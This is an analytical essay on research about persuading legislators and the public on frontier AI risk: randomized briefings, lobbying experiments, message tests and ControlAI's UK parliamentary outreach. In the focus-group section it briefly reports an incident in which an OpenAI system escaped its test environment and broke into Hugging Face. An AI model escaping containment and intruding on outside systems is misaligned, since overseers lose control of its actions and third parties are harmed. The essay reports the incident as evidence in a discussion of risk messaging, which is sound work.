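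Legislators also sign a bill only once their support passes some threshold. If a briefing made every senator slightly more favourable to a bill on AI safety testing, one who was almost ready to sign would do so, while one who strongly opposed it would oppose it a little less and still not sign. Only the first senator's change would appear in the public record, even though both had changed their views equally. Zelizer's results are therefore compatible with the parallel movement Coppock found in survey experiments.

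A third experiment in the same legislature suggests that discussion may reduce party divisions. A bipartisan caucus of first-term members drew bills at random and discussed them at its meetings. The discussions raised cosponsorship and votes for those bills, and the effect was largest among members outside the sponsor's party. Members normally supported the other party's bills less than their ideology alone would predict, and discussion almost eliminated this gap. However, the lottery selected bills rather than pairs of a member and a bill, which makes the estimates less precise. Zelizer had no firm explanation for why discussion worked better across parties than within them.

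### When a colleague had the briefing

Zelizer repeated the briefings the following year and combined the data from both years to test whether their effect spread between members. Most members shared an office suite with one or two others, often friends from neighbouring districts. Because a lottery decided who was briefed on each bill, he could estimate the effect on a member when only her officemate was briefed. The table gives the effect on cosponsorship in percentage points, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from his standard errors.

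| | Only the member had the briefing | Only an officemate had it | Both had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bills | 4.5 (0.8 to 8.2) | 3.5 (0.4 to 6.6) | 11.8 (6.1 to 17.5) |
| Bills that failed in committee | 5.2 (0.9 to 9.5) | 0.3 (−3.4 to 4.0) | 9.5 (2.4 to 16.6) |
| Bills that reached the floor | 3.4 (−3.1 to 9.9) | 8.6 (2.9 to 14.3) | 13.9 (4.1 to 23.7) |

An officemate's briefing was on average almost four-fifths as effective as the member's own. The officemate's briefing apparently mattered only for bills that reached the floor, which suggests that members ask a colleague for guidance only when they have to vote. The effect was largest when both officemates had been briefed. That estimate rests on only 88 pairs, but it suggests that hearing about a bill a second time is useful.

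Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, concludes that legislators influence one another, so changing one mind can change several. An advocate who can arrange only ten meetings might therefore do well to choose members whom others consult. But the experiment did not test this strategy, because members were chosen by lottery, regardless of their influence.

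### Polling before a vote in New Mexico

Zelizer gave legislators technical information about what a bill would do, while Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, gave legislators political information. They surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans around a special legislative session in 2008 and told half the legislators what voters in their own districts thought of a budget measure. Those legislators changed how they voted.

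The size of the effect is uncertain. Coppock (2015), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed the votes on the assumption that members share information with ideologically similar colleagues, and reported a total effect about twice as large as Butler and Nickerson had thought. Three other researchers tried to reproduce this result and found a coding error that had made all legislators look equally similar to one another. Coppock (2017), in *Information Spillovers*, withdrew the claim. His corrected estimates are that receiving the poll made a member 25 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill (95% interval −62.5 to +17.5), and that hearing about the poll from colleagues made a member 15 points less likely to do so (−32.5 to +20).

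These intervals are wide because Coppock tried to estimate two effects at once in one small legislature. They do not refute Butler and Nickerson's simpler comparison. But Coppock has withdrawn his finding that information spread between legislators in New Mexico, and Zelizer's results on officemates are better evidence that such spread occurs.

Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, who had earlier reported the backfire effect, also got a positive result when they sent state legislators letters about fact-checking that appealed to their interest in re-election. A politician can respond to such a letter by speaking more carefully, without changing her mind about any policy. Crowley and colleagues also reported success with a programme that pairs congressional offices with researchers. This programme is the closest model for AI researchers who want to help Congress over months instead of in one meeting.

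### A website that few legislators opened

Legislators often misjudge what their voters want, so Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 state legislators to a website with polling on policy issues. In the first of their two experiments, from October 2017 to January 2018, each legislator could see polls on four of eight subjects, including abortion, background checks for gun buyers and the minimum wage. Kalla and Porter randomly assigned legislators to see polls covering either their own district or only the surrounding region of the country. Despite repeated emails and phone calls, only 11% logged in. In the second experiment, 2.3% did.

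A separate survey later asked legislators what their voters thought about all eight subjects. Kalla and Porter scored the error in each answer from 0, for a perfect match with voters' views, to 1. The average error was 0.18 on subjects where legislators had seen polls from their own district, 0.18 where they had seen no polls, and 0.16 where they had seen only regional polls. Legislators' own policy views and expected votes were also no closer to voters' opinions on subjects where they had seen district polls.

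Kalla and Porter suggest that officials may resist factual information. This is possible, but only 22% of those who had logged in, fewer than 60 people, answered the later survey. The interval for the main comparison includes reductions in error of up to about a third, so the polls might have had an effect that large without the experiment detecting it. The survey also began two weeks after the last invitation, so legislators may have forgotten the numbers.

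*Understanding and reducing biases in elite beliefs about the electorate*, an article from the Midwest Political Science Association, describes a Swiss study with a more encouraging result. Its prompts, designed to stop legislators from relying on whichever voters came most easily to mind, made their beliefs about the electorate more accurate. Legislators can therefore correct such mistakes, at least when help comes in a form they use.

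Legislators may ignore voters even when they know what voters want. Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, studied cases where a legislator's ideology conflicted with citizens' preferences. Legislators followed their ideology 72% of the time, and those in competitive districts were no more likely than others to vote as their citizens preferred. Polls showing that voters fear AI may therefore do little to persuade a member who opposes regulation on principle.

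### How low take-up shrinks an effect

Suppose that a campaign emails a report on frontier AI to 1,000 legislators chosen at random, and that reading it makes a legislator ten percentage points more likely to support a bill. Only 20% open it. The report gains 20 supporters among the 200 readers and none among the other 800, so the effect across everyone who received it is

0.20 × 10 = 2 percentage points.

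Suppose 1,000 legislators are sent a report, 200 read it, and it has a ten-point effect on those readers. The average effect across all 1,000 is then two points, and a researcher comparing them with a control group would need about 25 times as many legislators to detect it as to detect a ten-point effect. A report that works well on its readers can therefore easily produce a null result. At the take-up in Kalla and Porter's second experiment, the average effect would be only 0.23 points.

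Excluding people who ignored the report would not solve the problem, because those who open a report on AI may already have been more interested than the control group. Kalla and Porter avoided this by giving some legislators regional polls and others district polls. The legislators who logged in to see each kind were presumably similar, so the two groups could be compared fairly. Low take-up therefore didn't dilute the effect on accuracy in their study, but it left them with very few people to compare.

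A campaign can use the two-point effect to estimate what another mailing would achieve, and the ten-point effect to estimate what it could gain by persuading more legislators to read the report. A personal visit can help a lot with this. Nearly every member Zelizer approached sat down with him, so his estimate for everyone assigned to a briefing is almost the same as the effect on those who had one.

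### Four attempts at lobbying

Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, worked with three lobbyists in two states. The first, a disabled veteran and former legislative intern, met members of the Southern legislature during the second year of Zelizer's briefings. Like Zelizer, he explained randomly chosen veterans' bills. The other two, who represented colleges in a Northern state, sent legislators fact sheets or economic forecasts about education funding and asked them to support that funding on Twitter. The table shows the share of legislators who publicly took the lobbyist's side, the effect adjusted for differences between bills, and an approximate 95% interval for that effect.

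| Experiment | Legislators | Not lobbied | Lobbied | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, advocate in person, cosponsorship | 81 | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (−5.3 to 2.9) |
| 2016, fact sheet in two emails, tweets | 210 | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (−4.1 to 1.3) |
| 2017, fact sheet by email and post, tweets | 206 | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (−4.2 to 2.4) |
| 2018, trade association's email, tweets | 196 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

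In the second and third experiments, the college lobbyist asked every legislator to tweet support for two programmes, and the lottery decided only which programme came with a fact sheet. Adding the fact sheet gained few or no tweets, but the experiments can't show whether the request itself worked. In the fourth experiment, the control group heard nothing from the trade association's president, but dozens of colleges were visiting legislators about the same subject at the time.

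Counting tweets may also have missed some of the support. One legislator answered the lobbyist, "I am on board and talking to our Higher Ed Chair." For a college that wants money in the budget, talking to the chair of the higher education committee is probably worth more than a tweet, but the researchers had no way to count it. Very few legislators tweeted. In the third experiment, for example, one legislator (1.2%) who had received the fact sheet in both years tweeted support, compared with two (2.4%) who had received it in neither.

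The 2018 result is imprecise, even though nobody in either group tweeted. If 3% of lobbied legislators would normally tweet, a group of 96 would still contain no tweeters about one time in twenty.

Other researchers have had mixed results with lobbying, according to Camp and colleagues. In Alan Yan's experiment, a phone call from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill, though calls from constituents may have helped. In an experiment by Christian Grose and three colleagues, lobbying legislative staff over dinner outside the capitol raised their legislators' public support for a budget item by 12 points, while the same conversation in the capitol building had no effect. The dinners presumably helped by creating goodwill or giving the lobbyist the staffer's undivided attention, since the policy information was available in both places.

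### Staffers and lobbyists

Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust information from a nonpartisan staffer more than the same information from a lobbyist. The 2016 experiment in the South is the only one here that can test this, because it randomized whether members heard about the veterans' bills from the advocate, the caucus staffer or nobody. Members cosponsored 26.7% of the bills the staffer was assigned to explain, ten percentage points more than in the control group.

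Most of that gap was due to chance, because the lottery had given the staffer more than his share of two popular bills. Once Camp and colleagues adjust for this, his effect falls to 4.0 points, with a standard error of 3.1 and a confidence interval from about −2 to +10. Neither the staffer nor the advocate had an effect distinguishable from zero in this experiment.

The difference between them is what matters for the claim about trust. It is 4.0 − (−1.2) = 5.2 points, and its standard error is roughly

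√(3.1² + 2.1²) ≈ 3.7 points,

which gives an interval from about −2 to +13. The staffer may have been much more persuasive than the advocate, or slightly less. His success in the previous year makes a real advantage more likely, but a comparison across years changes more than the messenger. There was also only one staffer and one advocate, so any difference could reflect their personalities as much as their positions.

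A staffer's advantage would still make sense, because legislators had less reason to discount what he told them. Zelizer's caucus was bipartisan, made no endorsements, and criticized the flawed bill in its briefing.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The experiments differed in several ways at once.

| | Who received the message | Messenger | Issue | Kind of information | Result |
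|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelizer | 74 of 76 met him in person | The legislature's own caucus | Pending veterans' bills | Technical | More cosponsors |
| Butler and Nickerson | Half the legislature | Outside researchers | A budget measure awaiting a vote | Political | Changed votes |
| Kalla and Porter | 11% logged in, then 2.3% | Outside researchers | Well-known national disputes | Political | No change detected |
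| Camp and colleagues, advocate | 22 of 24 met him in person | Outside advocate | Pending veterans' bills | Technical | No change detected |
| Camp and colleagues, Northern state | Unknown, though some replied | Professional lobbyists | Education funding in the budget | Technical | No change detected |

Whether legislators saw the message explains part of the pattern. But getting a meeting isn't enough, since the advocate met 92% of the members assigned to him and still had no detectable effect.

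Whether the information was technical or political doesn't explain which experiments succeeded. Technical information worked for Zelizer but not for the lobbyists, and political information changed votes in New Mexico but had no detectable effect on Kalla and Porter's legislators. The polls probably had different effects because of their subjects. Few New Mexico legislators would have built a career on that budget measure, whereas most state legislators had already chosen a side on abortion or gun control.

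Briefings, too, seem to work better when the issue is unsettled. Of the six veterans' bills in Zelizer's first experiment that reached the floor, only the flawed one drew any votes against it. He doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on a subject as familiar as Obamacare. But none of these experiments gave legislators the same facts about both an uncontroversial bill and a bitterly disputed one, so the importance of an issue being unsettled is an inference from comparing different studies.

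The effect of an approaching vote is harder to judge. Members were far more likely to follow an officemate on bills that were headed for a vote, but Zelizer's own briefings worked about as well on bills that never reached one. Bills that reach the floor also differ from bills that fail, so something other than the vote may explain why members followed their colleagues more on those bills. A deadline may be a good moment to ask for support, but the experiments do not suggest that earlier briefings are ineffective.

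A bill on frontier AI would have some of these advantages. Many legislators know little about the technical details, and a one-page explanation of what a bill requires of developers could reduce their uncertainty, especially if it came from a bipartisan caucus's own staff. But the bill would also attract lobbyists and, increasingly, party positions, which the veterans' bills mostly did not. A single briefing on a contested AI bill would therefore probably have a smaller effect than the five points Zelizer found.

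The experiments that changed legislators' public positions did not measure their beliefs, so they cannot show whether a briefing would make legislators think an AI catastrophe is more likely.

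## Message tests on the public and on AI experts

Researchers have tested warnings about AI on the public far more often than on legislators, and advocates use the results to decide what to tell lawmakers. The results seem to conflict because the tests measured different outcomes. Warnings of extinction made people more worried about a catastrophe in one set of experiments, but in two other tests they were the least effective at making people want to act. None of these tests measured how a legislator judges the risk after hearing the case for it.

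### Whether warnings raise concern

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and the UK to test critics' claim that the extinction frame distracts people from the harm AI already does. Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The University of Zurich's summary, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, reports that the catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of a catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater worry.

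These large experiments did not detect any distraction from extinction headlines. If each had four equal groups of about 830 people, it would usually have detected a fall in concern as small as 0.14 standard deviations. Extinction headlines are therefore unlikely to distract individual readers much.

Legislatures may differ from the public. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's finding does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Voters can take on a new worry without giving up an old one, but a committee chair with time for only one more hearing this year has to choose a topic. She might choose extinction risk even if she is still just as worried about deepfakes.

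Advocates also often stress that powerful AI may arrive soon, hoping that a near date will make people take the danger seriously. In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested a version of this message about jobs on 2,440 American adults, as UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes. Three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected AI to threaten a wide range of jobs, from software engineering to nursing, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group read no date.

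Only the group that read the 2060 date became significantly more worried about losing jobs than the control group. Support for responses such as retraining and a universal basic income hardly changed in any group. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable than a date two years away. It may also be a coincidence that 2060 was the date with a significant effect, because people who read a near date and people who read a distant one did not differ significantly in how alarmed they were.

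Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". But participants' own estimates of when jobs would disappear barely moved, so most of them seem not to have accepted the forecast in the first place. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people who did accept it would want new policies. It was also too small to detect modest effects. With about 610 people in each group, the minimum detectable effect on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly is

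2.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5 × 2 / 610) ≈ 0.08, or 8 percentage points.

A message that won over 4% of the public would be valuable to a campaign, and this experiment would probably have missed it.

People change their minds more readily on some other questions. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes a field experiment on governments' use of AI, in which citizens were open to learning about the technology and revising their views. Most adults have thought about whether their own job is safe, but few have had reason to form an opinion on how a ministry should use an algorithm. For most people, loss of control over an advanced AI system is probably more like the ministry question than the jobs question, though neither study covered it.

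### Whether warnings make people act

Social Change Lab, a UK organisation that studies social movements, wanted to know which harms move people from concern to action. In Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, it reports a 2026 randomised trial of 3,467 British adults. The trial compared 11 arguments about AI, on subjects including surveillance, biased algorithms, job losses and the environment. AI's environmental impact was the strongest predictor of willingness to act, job losses ranked much lower, and extinction came last.

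The top and bottom of this ranking are more reliable than the middle. If each participant read one argument, about 315 people read each, which was enough to reliably detect a difference between two arguments only if it was at least 0.22 standard deviations. Arguments ranked next to each other could easily have swapped places in another sample.

Social Change Lab also found that anger was more strongly associated with action than fear or anxiety was. This doesn't show that anger causes action, because the emotions weren't randomly assigned. For example, people who already go to protests may both anger more easily and be more likely to agree to sign a petition.

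The environmental argument also has a practical advantage. Social Change Lab points out that a data centre needs a planning application, a zoning decision and a water permit, and that elected officials can refuse them. A resident who dislikes the project knows where to go and what to ask for, while someone who has just read that AI could end humanity may be far more frightened and have no idea what to do. A trial could separate the effect of the danger from the effect of the remedy by pairing each argument with an equally specific request, such as an email to a named official about a vote next week.

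What counted as action also matters. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab planned to measure both intentions and behaviour such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. It also warned that messages that work in a controlled setting may fail outside it. Social Change Lab advises campaigns, and its recent funders included the Climate Emergency Fund. A replication by researchers with no stake in the answer would be useful, though none of this makes the environmental result wrong.

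The Seismic Foundation reached a similar conclusion about extinction by another method. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by children. Existential risk came last overall, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

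This method, called maximum difference scaling, is good at ranking messages because respondents can't call all of them excellent. But it shows only how messages compare with each other. If an extinction message persuaded 20 people in 100 to sign a petition, and the other messages each persuaded between 22 and 25, extinction would probably come last, yet a campaign that used it would lose only a few signatures per 100 people. Trippenbach and colleagues did not observe whether people signed petitions or called their representatives, so the size of the loss is unknown.

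A single badly written message can also lower a theme's average score. The mental health theme scored poorly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average was close to zero, the midpoint of the scale. Extinction also had only three messages, but its poor result in Britain makes unlucky wording a less likely explanation for its low score.

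Trippenbach and colleagues think that people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The test did not distinguish between these explanations. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern mass death, but they did better than messages about extinction and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest participants. This is weak evidence against the first explanation. Catastrophic misuse of AI is part of frontier AI risk, so the results do not show that the public responds badly to every frontier risk.

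Jobs came first in the Seismic test but well down the list in Social Change Lab's. The tests took place in different countries and used different methods, but the simplest reason may be that the Seismic test's six themes did not include the environment, so jobs did not have to compete with it. Trippenbach and colleagues also heard in focus groups that people care deeply about jobs but seldom connect the threat to politics, because they see retraining as their own responsibility. A worker who thinks this way might well rate a message about jobs as compelling but not act on it.

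### How a frame can worry people without moving them

Hoes and Gilardi compared people who had read about a catastrophe with people who had not. The mobilisation tests compared messages with one another. An extinction message can therefore beat silence and still lose to every other message, as in these invented figures:

| What people read | Willing to write to their representative |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 10% |
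| A warning about extinction | 13% |
| A warning about a local data centre | 20% |

The 13% may understate how many people the warning worried. Most people would write a letter only if they believed it could help, and they could reasonably doubt that a letter to a local politician would stop the world's largest technology companies.

These results are much more useful for getting constituents to write to a senator than for deciding what to say to the senator herself. She can call a hearing or draft an amendment, so the helplessness that may stop a voter from acting should matter less to her. She also has to decide whether the warning is correct, whereas participants only had to pick the most compelling of four messages. If an advocate drops extinction from a briefing because it mobilises the public badly, and talks about water use instead, the senator may end up keen to regulate data centres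 but no better informed about loss of control.

The Seismic report favors a different route, in which public pressure over everyday harms makes AI a political priority and so creates demand for rules against the larger risks too. This may be right, but the report's message test didn't examine it. Pressure over chatbots that befriend children could produce a good law on chatbots for children without leading to any rules on the larger risks.

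### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) provides the most direct measure of belief in extinction. It reports a survey of the audience at a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. He then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, who raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Before and after the event, audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

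Among the 89 people whose two surveys could be matched, the median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of participants did not change their answer. People chose from seven broad bands, so the median can jump a whole band when only a few people change their answers. The table shows how the changes varied with how much people said they had already heard about the subject. It leaves out the one person who had heard nothing.

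| Earlier familiarity | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Bayesian reasoning predicts roughly this pattern. The groups gave similar estimates before the event, so a lower starting point does not explain why the newcomers changed theirs more. They probably held their first answers less firmly, like the senator who took her figure from the radio. Newcomers also gained the most confidence, so the next speaker may find them harder to persuade.

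The study's design is weak, however. It had no control group, so nobody knows how the answers would have changed after an hour on another subject. The survey was anonymous, but people saw the same questions again just after listening to a persuasive author, and some may have given the answer they thought was wanted. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and people who were unmoved by the talk may have been more likely to leave early. Soares also co-wrote the study of his own talk.

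Kestin and Soares waited until after the event to ask people how familiar they had been with the subject beforehand. People who had just heard several surprising arguments might decide that they had known only "a little", while those who had heard nothing new might say that they had known a great deal. This could produce part of the pattern in the table even if everyone had arrived equally well informed.

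The result for experts is particularly fragile because it depends on ten people, two of whom lowered their estimates. Even if experts were as likely to raise their estimates as people who had heard a great deal, there would be about an 8% chance (0.78¹⁰) that none of the ten would do so. The audience was also unusual because it already put the risk at around 50%. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% on a similar question that did not assume companies proceed unimpeded. The result therefore does not show how the same talk would affect a sceptical legislator.

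### What AI experts did with a short text

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to testing people who already had informed beliefs. (P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 (about 10%) took part. They were mostly academics, with some engineers and AI safety researchers.

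Participants rated nine statements about AI, read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and rated the statements again. Three of the texts were a summary of the danger by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an older essay by Bill Joy that dealt mainly with other technologies. The baseline was a WIRED article about AI that mentioned neither extinction nor superhuman systems. Views moved slightly towards greater concern, but no text had a statistically significant effect.

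Field suggests that people may have been defensive and found it hard to update their beliefs. The sample was too small to show this. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. Their ratings of the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks had a standard deviation of 1.19 on a five-point scale, so the minimum detectable difference between two texts is

2.8 × 1.19 × √(2 / 22) ≈ 1.0 point.

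Using each person's first rating would lower the figure to about 0.6 points if first and second ratings had a correlation of 0.8. That is still a lot to expect from less than five minutes' reading, especially for people who work on AI.

Some participants also gave reasons for resisting. One complained that a text naively assumed the trend in a graph must continue. Another said that the reading only dramatised events and contained no evidence. These objections may be excuses, but a careful scientist would raise them too, and a longer text with better evidence might have answered them. Participants rated Russell's summary the most favourably. An advocate might therefore prefer a sober explanation to a vivid scenario when briefing a technically trained legislator, though Field found no significant difference in how much the texts changed participants' beliefs.

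Field's other explanation for scepticism is unfamiliarity. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek certain things, such as their own survival. Of his participants, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Worry may also lead people to read more about AI safety. If legislators resemble these experts, teaching them the field's vocabulary will not by itself change their views much.

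### Stories in which the reader is the main character

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that helps people write stories in which a distant danger affects them personally. It asks about a person's circumstances, invents the start of an event that would affect them, and suggests phrases while they write the rest. In one experiment, with 1,007 American adults, those who used the system to write about themselves described waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the other, with 894 adults, they described a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily life. Neither subject is frontier AI risk, but a satellite attack is also a technical danger that few people have experienced.

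In each experiment, one control group read a story by an expert, and the other used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the effect of the personal story in standard deviations.

| Subject and comparison | How close the risk felt | Support for policy |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding, against the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
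| Satellite security, against the expert's story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite security, against unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The personal stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but they clearly raised policy support only for satellite security. Making a danger feel close is therefore not enough to change what people want done about it. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect on policy support for satellites because the subject is less divisive. They also measured that support with two questions on science funding in one experiment and seven more sensitive questions on satellites in the other, so the questions may explain some of the difference.

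The effect again depended on what people already knew. Among people who knew little about science funding, the personal story raised support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert's story, but it had practically no effect among those who knew more. In the satellite experiment, the story raised support even among people who knew more about the subject.

These stories worked, whereas the AI in Costello and colleagues' experiment mostly failed when it had to persuade conspiracy believers without evidence. This is probably because the believers had a definite factual claim to defend, while few people have a fixed opinion on satellite security. The satellite questions also covered the importance of the problem, spending on it, and opposition to cuts, but not the likelihood of an attack. A story that someone has just made up about her own commute is no evidence of that likelihood.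 An advocate could usefully ask a legislator to imagine a week-long failure of the hospital computers in her district. This might make her care more about the danger, but the advocate would still need evidence that it could happen.

### When an incident replaces a warning

Engagious, a research firm, ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in late July 2026 and again in August. Participants used dials to record their reactions as they listened to a script about AI risk. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies. Liberals found these fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident from that summer, in which OpenAI's system escaped its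 test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Future dangers that participants had dismissed as scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

Conservatives may have suspected the executives of advertising how powerful their products are, whereas a break-in at another company is harder to explain away.

But the August script also changed in other ways. It admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced a weak argument that AI makes people stupid with one that it is dehumanising. Engagious does not report assigning people to the two scripts at random. News coverage between the rounds is a less likely cause, because most participants hadn't heard of the incident before their session. Engagious calls the persuasive effect "sizable" without giving a figure, and its summary doesn't give the number of participants or name a sponsor. Focus groups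 are usually small, and a few talkative people can sway the rest. The finding is a good reason to run an experiment that randomly assigns people to hear the executives, hear about the incident, or hear both.

Participants in the July groups supported all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" in general, which fits Jacobson and colleagues' account of how the choice of policy tool can introduce partisan conflict. An advocate who only needs a vote for incident reporting may therefore not have to convince a legislator that AI could end humanity. However, a legislator who votes for it on other grounds may see little reason to defend it when companies ask her to weaken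 it.

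## What advocates' briefings and demonstrations have recorded

Advocates have briefed hundreds of legislators on frontier AI risk, and a few have published accounts of the briefings. The fullest record comes from ControlAI and its adviser García Martínez. Nearly half of the parliamentarians the group briefed later signed a statement that mentions human extinction. This is good evidence that a small group can get legislators to take a public position on the risk, but much weaker evidence that a briefing changes what they believe.

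### From a cold email to a signature

ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza lists the five steps of its method: cold outreach, a briefing, a signature, a public statement and action in Parliament. An adviser writes to a parliamentarian who has probably never heard of the group, then sends reminders. García Martínez reports that nobody got angry about her reminders and some people thanked her for them. The briefing takes about 45 minutes, usually with two people from ControlAI. They ask the parliamentarian to sign the campaign's statement and to suggest a colleague who might be interested.

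The statement begins by saying that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies want the world to prioritise reducing the risk of extinction from AI. It then claims that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and calls for the UK to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. A member could honestly sign this without thinking extinction likely, because the statement attributes that worry to other people. But her name would still appear next to the word "extinction", and a journalist may ask her about it.

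García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, according to her later account for ControlAI. About 42% were with MPs or their staff, or roughly 59 of the 650 MPs. The rest were with the House of Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 supporters, 93 of them at Westminster. According to lgonza, about 48.5% of the politicians who had not backed the campaign before meeting ControlAI went on to sign.

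ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings by then. Even if all of them were with people who had not yet signed, that rate gives only

0.485 × 160 ≈ 78 signatures.

The other 47 or so supporters appear to have signed without a briefing, or before theirs began. lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures to the more than 10,000 emails constituents sent, so most of the 47 presumably responded to a written request or followed a colleague's example. If more than a third of supporters needed no briefing, some of those who had one would probably have signed without it.

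Colleagues' example seems to have influenced legislators. García Martínez found the first supporters the hardest to win, because taking a stance felt riskier when nobody else had. Once 40 or 50 people had signed, supporters began introducing her to others and she found meetings easier to get. This fits Zelizer's finding that legislators follow officemates who have had a briefing. By early 2026 she thought the message was spreading "faster and faster", but the number of signatures was growing more slowly. The table combines her figures with those from lgonza, Andrea's (2026) summary of ControlAI's 2025 results, and ControlAI's website, *Superintelligent AI*.

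| Date | UK supporters |
|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | About 23, if one in three of the first 70 had signed |
| December 2025 | Over 100 |
| Early 2026 | Over 110 |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 |
| August 2026 | Over 125 |

The campaign gained about 11 supporters a month between May and December 2025, about five a month from then until May 2026, and apparently few over the summer. ControlAI may have shifted its effort to parliamentary action and other countries, and its website may be out of date. Growth would also slow if the most receptive members had signed first, in which case the 48.5% would be a poor guide to how the members ControlAI has yet to meet would respond.

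### A statement that nobody was supposed to sign

When ControlAI first showed its statement to several staffers and MPs, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez admits that she believed them at times. More than 100 parliamentarians later signed the statement.

MPs can evidently misjudge one another, which is another reason to be careful with Yonder's poll, where MPs predicted which arguments would persuade their colleagues. The signatures do not show that extinction is the best frame for legislators, because every parliamentarian saw the same statement. More or fewer might have signed one that mentioned only national security. ControlAI could have tested this by sending each version to a random half of the members, as researchers have done to compare frames on the public.

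García Martínez would probably have kept the word whatever the result. She thinks that it accurately conveys how leading experts see the risk, and that lawmakers soon stop trusting an advocate who changes the message for each audience.

### What the adviser learned from her meetings

Most of the parliamentarians García Martínez met knew AI only from occasional chatbot use, so she avoids words such as "jailbreaking" and "frontier systems". She also gives them lines they can repeat, such as "AI is grown, not built", meaning that developers train a system on data instead of writing its behaviour line by line. Members who sign will have to explain why to constituents and colleagues, so those who followed the argument in the meeting but cannot reconstruct it a week later have a good reason to stay silent.

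Some parliamentarians suspect that the heads of AI companies exaggerate the danger to attract investment. Conservatives in Engagious' focus groups may have suspected the same. García Martínez responds by citing people who had something to lose by speaking. The AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and some company employees were willing to give up shares worth millions of dollars. On the Bayesian account, this is a sensible reply, because a person who has something to lose by giving a warning is less likely to give one that the facts don't support.

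The closest she comes to evidence on firmly held beliefs is her account of people like the parliamentarian who trusted company boards to stop anything too risky. She advises asking them whether boards always prevent harm, and reports that most people quickly see that boards don't and become more open to the argument. But it is easy to concede a general point to a polite visitor, and she doesn't report whether those who did were later more likely to sign.

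Another parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through an explanation to ask what they could do about the problem. She now raises specific next steps much earlier. The same need for something to act on may explain why extinction came last in Social Change Lab's trial.

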